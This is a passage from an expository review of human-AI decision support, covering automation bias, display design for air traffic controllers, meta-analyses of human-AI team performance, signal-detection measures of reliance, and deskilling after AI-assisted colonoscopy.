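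In an online experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

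When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw the evidence for all three prices. When the model was right, the first group disagreed with it 18% of the time and the second group 24%. People with all the evidence also had better Brier scores (0.27 against 0.29) and took no longer. Another group, which saw the model's evidence without knowing which price it supported, did badly, disagreeing with the model in 41% of the cases it had right. Showing the justification for an answer while hiding the answer seems to combine the drawbacks of the other two approaches.

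A model still influences people when its recommendation is removed, because it also produces the evidence they see. If all that evidence favors one option, the display is effectively a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence displayed favored a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the British public whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, those who saw a recommendation and those who only explored evidence. The recommendation did change how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, as measured by *c*, a statistic for a person's leaning towards yes or no.

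People without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a *c* of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, and a recommendation with the option to explore alternatives lowered it by 0.21. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without AI. Letting people explore alternatives therefore did not undo the effect of a recommendation already on the screen.

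Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. That would follow if the same shift occurred in forensic work. In their experiment, however, people began with a strong leaning one way, and the recommendations weakened it. Whether the shift does harm depends on which mistake is worse. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but this goes beyond their evidence, because the participants were lay people and "expertise" meant how much they already knew about the task.

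In the word task, people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. The groups in the house-price experiment took equal time, but all of them had evidence to read, including the group with a prediction. The extra time in the word task may simply be the time it takes to consider evidence.

### Showing the limits of the work

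Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out ecological interface design in 1992. The designer analyzes what physics, equipment and rules allow, then displays those limits so the operator can see which actions are possible. The ring around the westbound flight works this way. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a similar display called the solution space diagram. For each heading the aircraft could take, the software calculates how close it would come to other aircraft and colors the headings that would bring it too close.

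A display of limits does not single out one solution, so the controller has no answer to anchor on. It can also help the controller check a recommendation, because an arrow that points into a red zone is visibly wrong. But if the ring and the recommendation rely on the same faulty position data, the arrow may point into a zone that only looks safe.

In 2017, Borst and colleagues studied how to help air traffic controllers notice when a faulty sensor lay behind a piece of advice, according to a summary titled *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*. They added explicit links between the radar picture and the solution space diagram, which significantly improved the detection and diagnosis of faults in complex simulated traffic. This result supports adding the links, but it does not establish that the diagram is better than an ordinary radar display.

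Designers can use this approach only where they can calculate the limits. Equations connect an aircraft's heading to its distance from other traffic, and a pump's speed to the pressure in a pipe. An intelligence analyst has no comparable equation for working out which interpretations of an intercepted message are possible.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Software could also suggest what the operator would have done anyway. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this with 16 professional controllers in simulated traffic. Controllers accepted suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded faster when the suggestions matched their own way of solving conflicts. But they still rejected 25% of the suggestions based on their own earlier solutions, believing that these came from a machine.

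*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up by the same team, looked for explanations of the earlier results other than a bias against machines. It involved 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The controllers first solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, mixed in with other traffic so that they wouldn't recognize it. About two weeks later, they saw it again with suggestions on the screen.

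Five experienced controllers received suggestions labeled as coming from either a controller or automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the test had little chance of revealing whether the label biased acceptance. Two of the controllers said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. In the questionnaire, the controllers rated the suggestions labeled as human as somewhat safer and closer to their own solutions, even though the suggestions were the same under both labels.

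The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's style, which is not a significant difference. They said the fuller of two versions of the solution space diagram made the reasons for a suggestion easier to understand, but it did not change how many suggestions they accepted.

The best explanation for the 25% may be that people don't always solve the same problem the same way. Ten of the 14 controllers were consistent in all four attempts, but only if they could meet any one of four definitions of consistency, such as always turning the same aircraft or always passing behind. A hypothetical controller who turns one aircraft 85% of the time and the other 15% would give different solutions on two attempts about 25% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). That controller might reject a quarter of their own past solutions without any bias against machines.

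Rejecting these suggestions was also not a mistake, because the researchers had told the controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for alternatives. Westin and colleagues suggest that new software should start with advice in each controller's own style and gradually depart from it as trust develops. This would probably raise acceptance, but they acknowledge that matching people's style can reproduce their errors. It also makes agreement between the software and a controller weaker evidence that a plan is sound.

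### Choosing a form for the time available

Making people think first takes time. Even with eight minutes before the two aircraft meet, a 30-second wait like the one in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is long for a controller who is also handling a dozen other flights. In the word task, people needed about 20 seconds more to explore the evidence than to read a recommendation. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore, and he doubts that it will reduce mental effort.

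When only seconds remain, a direct instruction is the only practical form of advice. Airborne collision-avoidance systems give such instructions, and pilots must follow them, so no one has to decide in the moment whose judgment to trust. None of the experiments in this section tested decisions that fast, so the case for direct instructions rests on the shortage of time and on accidents such as Überlingen.

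In some emergencies, a system can show the evidence before its recommendation without adding a delay. In the simulated medical emergencies in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), information appeared on the display as it came in, and any recommendation followed after all of it had arrived. The clinicians could therefore start forming a view before they saw the advice.

Software can also explore the options for the operator. Méndez and Thraves (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, propose this for racing teams, which must decide on each lap whether to change tires. Their software simulates the rest of the race under each possible action and displays the range of likely finishing positions, so a strategist can compare a safe choice with a risky one. They applied it to eight races from 2024. On some laps, another action did better in the simulations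 than both the team's choice and the software's recommendation, which is a good reason to show more than one option. Because they used past races, they couldn't test how well strategists would read the comparison with only seconds to decide.

The harm from errors matters as well as the time. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong and lowered it by about five when the suggestion was right. Showing evidence for every price in the house-price experiment reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 21 points and increased disagreement with right ones by about seven. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, designs with these effects reduce total harm only when the tool is wrong in more than about a fifth to a quarter of cases. If it is wrong once in 20 cases, they reduce total harm only when accepting wrong advice is more than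 about five or six times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

These thresholds are rough because they come from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and because people who disagreed with a wrong price prediction could still have chosen another wrong price. The calculation also assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate tool. They might check it less, which would make forcing more valuable.

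The table gives the forms that seem most suitable.

| Time to decide | Errors cheap or easy to reverse | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Recommendation | Instruction, with a rule agreed in advance |
| About a minute | Recommendation with a short reason | Display of limits, with a critic for plans the operator enters |
| Several minutes or more | Recommendation, or a critic if skills need practice | Own judgment first, or evidence for and against each option |

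Much of this is judgment. The evidence is best for the lower right-hand cell, where people in the experiments copied fewer of the tool's mistakes but usually didn't get better results overall. The choice of a critic relies mainly on the blood-bank study, which didn't involve directing aircraft under time pressure. None of these experiments compared all five forms on the same task.

A single display could also move from one form to another as time runs out. Eight minutes before the two aircraft meet, the controller would see the warning and the ring, and could enter a plan for the software to check. If the controller still hadn't entered a plan when three minutes were left, the display would recommend a turn. If the aircraft still came too close, the collision-avoidance systems on board would instruct the pilots. The controller would have several minutes to think of the storm before any advice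 appeared, and a distracted controller would still get a recommendation while a turn could keep the aircraft apart.

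## Testing whether a tool improves the operator's awareness

A display might warn controllers of a conflict first and recommend a turn only as time runs out. The easiest test of whether it helps is how often controllers make the right decision with it, but that average doesn't measure whether they understand the traffic.

Suppose the software's recommendations are right in 95 of 100 conflicts. One controller accepts all of them and makes 95 right decisions. Another keeps watching the traffic, rejects three of the five bad recommendations, wrongly rejects three good ones, and also makes 95 right decisions. If the software fails the next day, the second controller will probably cope and the first may not.

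An average also consists mostly of routine cases. If breakdowns are rare, the average will look good even where the tool leaves operators worse at handling them, a pattern called the lumberjack effect, whose existence Wickens and colleagues defend.

### What a sufficient test includes

| Part of the test | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|
| Operators work without the tool | How well they decide and how much they know unaided |
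| The tool runs alone on the same cases | Whether the operator adds anything to it |
| Operators work with the tool while it is right | How much good advice they use |
| Operators work with the tool while it is wrong | How many of its errors they catch |
| The tool stops working partway through | Whether they can take over |
| Operators answer questions about the situation | Whether they have their own picture of it |
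| Operators answer questions about the tool | Whether they know what it is doing and with what data |
| Everyone repeats the sessions after several weeks | Whether habits or skills have changed |

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a forecast based on an old route or a suggested turn toward a storm. Some should be omissions, such as two converging aircraft that the software doesn't mark. Researchers should record whether the controller noticed the pair and how soon.

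Choosing how many errors to include in the test is harder. If the software is wrong 2% of the time in service, researchers who keep that rate need about 5,000 recommendations to observe 100 wrong ones, for example by showing 100 to each of 50 controllers. Making 20% of them wrong would save time, but controllers would soon learn to check everything, and the test would overstate how many errors they catch at work.

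Questions about the traffic ("Which flights are at 35,000 feet?") and about the tool ("Which route is the software using for the westbound flight?") should have factual answers, as in SAGAT and SPAM. The best time to ask about the traffic is just after the software has failed, so that researchers can compare the controllers' scores with those of controllers who worked without it.

### People, AI and the two together

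Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, show why a test needs to measure both the operator alone and the tool alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

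People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which places the average person with AI at roughly the 74th percentile of people working alone. But the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call the first result "human augmentation", but it concerns performance, not understanding, because people who copied every answer from a superior AI would also do better than people working alone.

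People working with an AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team used the same study design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

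Picking the better performer after seeing the results favors whichever one was lucky, so the benchmark makes the combination of person and AI look slightly worse than it is when the two perform about equally well alone. The experiments also varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any one tool, and they did not include tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same team's earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether the person added anything.

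Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations caused the gains, because the experiments that offered them may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The agreement between the two analyses is encouraging, but the update is not an independent replication.

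### Telling good judgment from agreement

Signal detection theory can separate operators who judge advice well from those who simply agree with it. In a hypothetical trial, each operator uses one of two displays to view 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. In this trial, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
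| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 88 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 86 |
| *d*′ | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| *c* | −0.95 | −0.38 |

For display A, *d*′ = *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.60) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39. For display B, *d*′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.30) = 1.282 + 0.524 ≈ 1.81. Operators with B accepted half as many wrong recommendations, but a developer who measured acceptance would choose A, and one who measured correct decisions would see little difference between the displays.

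The values of *c* show that operators with display A leaned more strongly toward agreeing, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. If they became more cautious with the same *d*′ and accepted only 72 right recommendations, they would still accept about nine wrong ones, compared with six for B. Display B therefore seems to help people tell right advice from wrong. For a single operator, however, the difference between 12 and 6 wrong acceptances could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.11), so the trial would need many operators.

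The choice of display depends not only on *d*′ but also on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the tool is wrong. With display B, operators reject four more good recommendations and accept six fewer bad ones, so B does less harm unless rejecting a good recommendation is more than one and a half times as harmful as accepting a bad one. If the developers improved the tool until only five recommendations in 100 were wrong, and operators still accepted the same percentages of good and bad ones, operators would make about 92 correct decisions with display A and about 89 with B. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, B is better only if the tool is wrong more than about one time in seven.

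*d*′ can also be high for people who ignore the tool. If every recommendation is a yes-or-no answer, an operator who is right 90% of the time and never looks at the tool will agree with about 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. That gives a *d*′ of about 2.56, even though the tool contributed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly points out that agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice affected what people did.

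Researchers can record people's own decisions before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and sorts the cases where the person and the AI disagree into four outcomes. A person who starts with the right answer can keep it or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who starts with a wrong answer can switch to the AI's right one or keep their own. But asking for a decision first changes how people use advice, so the results may not apply to a tool that shows its recommendation immediately. To test such a tool, researchers can compare its users with similar operators who judge the same cases without it.

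*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed disagreements between people and AI in ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled figures imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4. Including cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start would raise it to about 0.8, but part of that apparent skill at judging advice would come from what people already knew.

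Berger and colleagues also tested a different arrangement on the same data. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. On average, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but they would not if mistakes in the cases the AI got wrong were about three times as harmful as the others. The arrangement would also have required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

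### How people change with use

A one-day trial tests people who are new to the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51, or 18.6%, examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use or carried over after people lost access to it. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

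The count is approximate because it comes from a rapid review in which an AI tool searched for papers and extracted the data, and one researcher corrected the results. The researcher made 36 changes to the entries on repeated use and 95 to those on trial design. These corrections are also a reason to be cautious about the automated meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, although it used a different system.

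Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a longer trial can separate. In an invented example, researchers compare four groups of controllers in the sixth week.

| Group | Right decisions in week 6 |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Get the tool for the first time in week 6 | 80% |
| Have had the tool since week 1 | 76% |
| Had the tool for five weeks, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain for first-time users, here 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of four points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of six points. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it, a loss of four points. Comparing only long-term users with people who never had the tool would show the six-point gain but neither loss.

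To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. This requires many participants, so they suggest considering a simpler trial with just the first two groups when there are few operators. The simpler trial can measure only the global effect. A third common design provides the tool for a random selection of each person's cases. That can give misleading results because people's unaided decisions may already reflect what they learned, or stopped doing, while using the tool.

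Growing automation bias can even raise the average accuracy of people's decisions. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with a tool more often the longer they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time. If people agree with it in 70% of cases, they make the right decision 62% of the time. If they agree in 90% of cases, they are right 74% of the time, but they also accept 90% of the tool's wrong answers instead of 70%. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would think the staff were learning to use the tool well.

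### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that people may lose skill after using AI comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and Baiocchi, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced software to help find polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

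Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the doctors started using AI and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the software caused the drop, doctors who had used AI for only a few weeks missed adenomas they would have found before.

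The study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed during the winter could have contributed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with AI, which is below the earlier rate without it. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the low figure suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

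Even if the software was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to the software pointing out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off. Patients would be harmed either way, but a reminder or a few unaided cases at the start of a session might be enough to restore attention, whereas a lost skill would take more practice. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether detection recovers within a few days of working without AI.

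### Do awareness scores predict performance?

In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) doubt that questions about the situation reliably predict how well operators work. Reliable predictions would let researchers skip some of the expensive trials with planted errors. The team pooled 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of situation awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26. If the scores follow normal curves, the operator with the higher awareness score would perform better in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The results varied widely, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for a single correlation.

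Endsley's own meta-analysis was much more favorable, finding that awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies with objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46 (cited in Endsley and Sasangohar, 2025, in *Human factors and ergonomics*). By the same calculation, the more aware of two operators would perform better about 65% of the time.

*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the difference to Endsley's method. She counted a paper as fully predictive if it reported at least one significant positive correlation, however many others were not significant, and she left nonsignificant correlations out of the average. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, one test would have a 41% chance of reaching significance, and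 three independent tests would have about a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result. Her method therefore almost guarantees a high share of "predictive" papers.

Bakdash and colleagues then reanalyzed 38 of the papers, keeping all 241 correlations, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. With 24 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two cutoffs, so her method could hardly have produced a low average.

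Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. The objection is reasonable, because nobody would expect a controller's knowledge of fuel levels to predict how well the controller keeps aircraft apart, and including such pairs lowers the average. But it doesn't justify using statistical significance to decide which pairs are relevant, and Endsley and Sasangohar don't address that criticism in their reply. Researchers could settle the matter by naming the relevant pairs before they collect data, then reporting every result.

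*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, again found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. The evidence therefore supports some connection, but its average strength is probably below 0.46.

Experienced controllers may know more about the traffic and handle it better, but this correlation doesn't show that a display that raises awareness scores will improve decisions. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who saw the age of the agent's information knew more about their surroundings but also accepted more of the agent's bad advice.

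A weak correlation between awareness and performance can also mislead, by making awareness seem less important than it is. While a good tool is working, an operator who knows little about the situation may perform as well as one who knows a lot, because both follow the same sound advice. Awareness should matter most when the tool is wrong or absent. A study with few such cases could find almost no correlation even if awareness were essential in an emergency.

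### Accepting a tool and monitoring it in service

Before accepting a tool, an organization should decide how many of the tool's errors operators must catch and how well they must cope without it, then test both directly. Awareness scores alone are not enough to justify accepting a tool, but they can help explain a failure. If controllers know the traffic well but miss errors caused by an old route, they may need to see which route the tool used. If they understand the tool but can't say where the aircraft are, more information about the tool is unlikely to help.

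A successful trial doesn't guarantee that operators will still catch errors a year later, so the organization has to keep testing. A rising acceptance rate could mean that the tool has improved or that operators have stopped checking its advice. In a simulator, where the right answers are known, the organization can separately track how often operators accept right and wrong advice.

Regular sessions without the tool's help could give operators practice and supervisors evidence. The software can still run in the background and record what it would have recommended, so supervisors can compare its answers with the operator's. They should combine results from many people before drawing conclusions. In 50 colonoscopies, a drop like the one in Poland would mean finding adenomas in about 11 patients instead of 14, which is well within the range of chance. Reliably detecting that drop would take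 about 800 examinations before the tool is introduced and 800 after.

A doctor who switches off effective polyp-detection software to stay in practice may miss an adenoma that it would have marked. Practicing on recorded examinations avoids that risk and can include cases in which the software was wrong, but it doesn't exercise the skill of moving the camera. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training against overreliance, and offering advice only in cases where it is likely to help, but they test neither measure. An organization that adopts either measure could introduce it to some teams before others, then compare how well each team works with the tool off.
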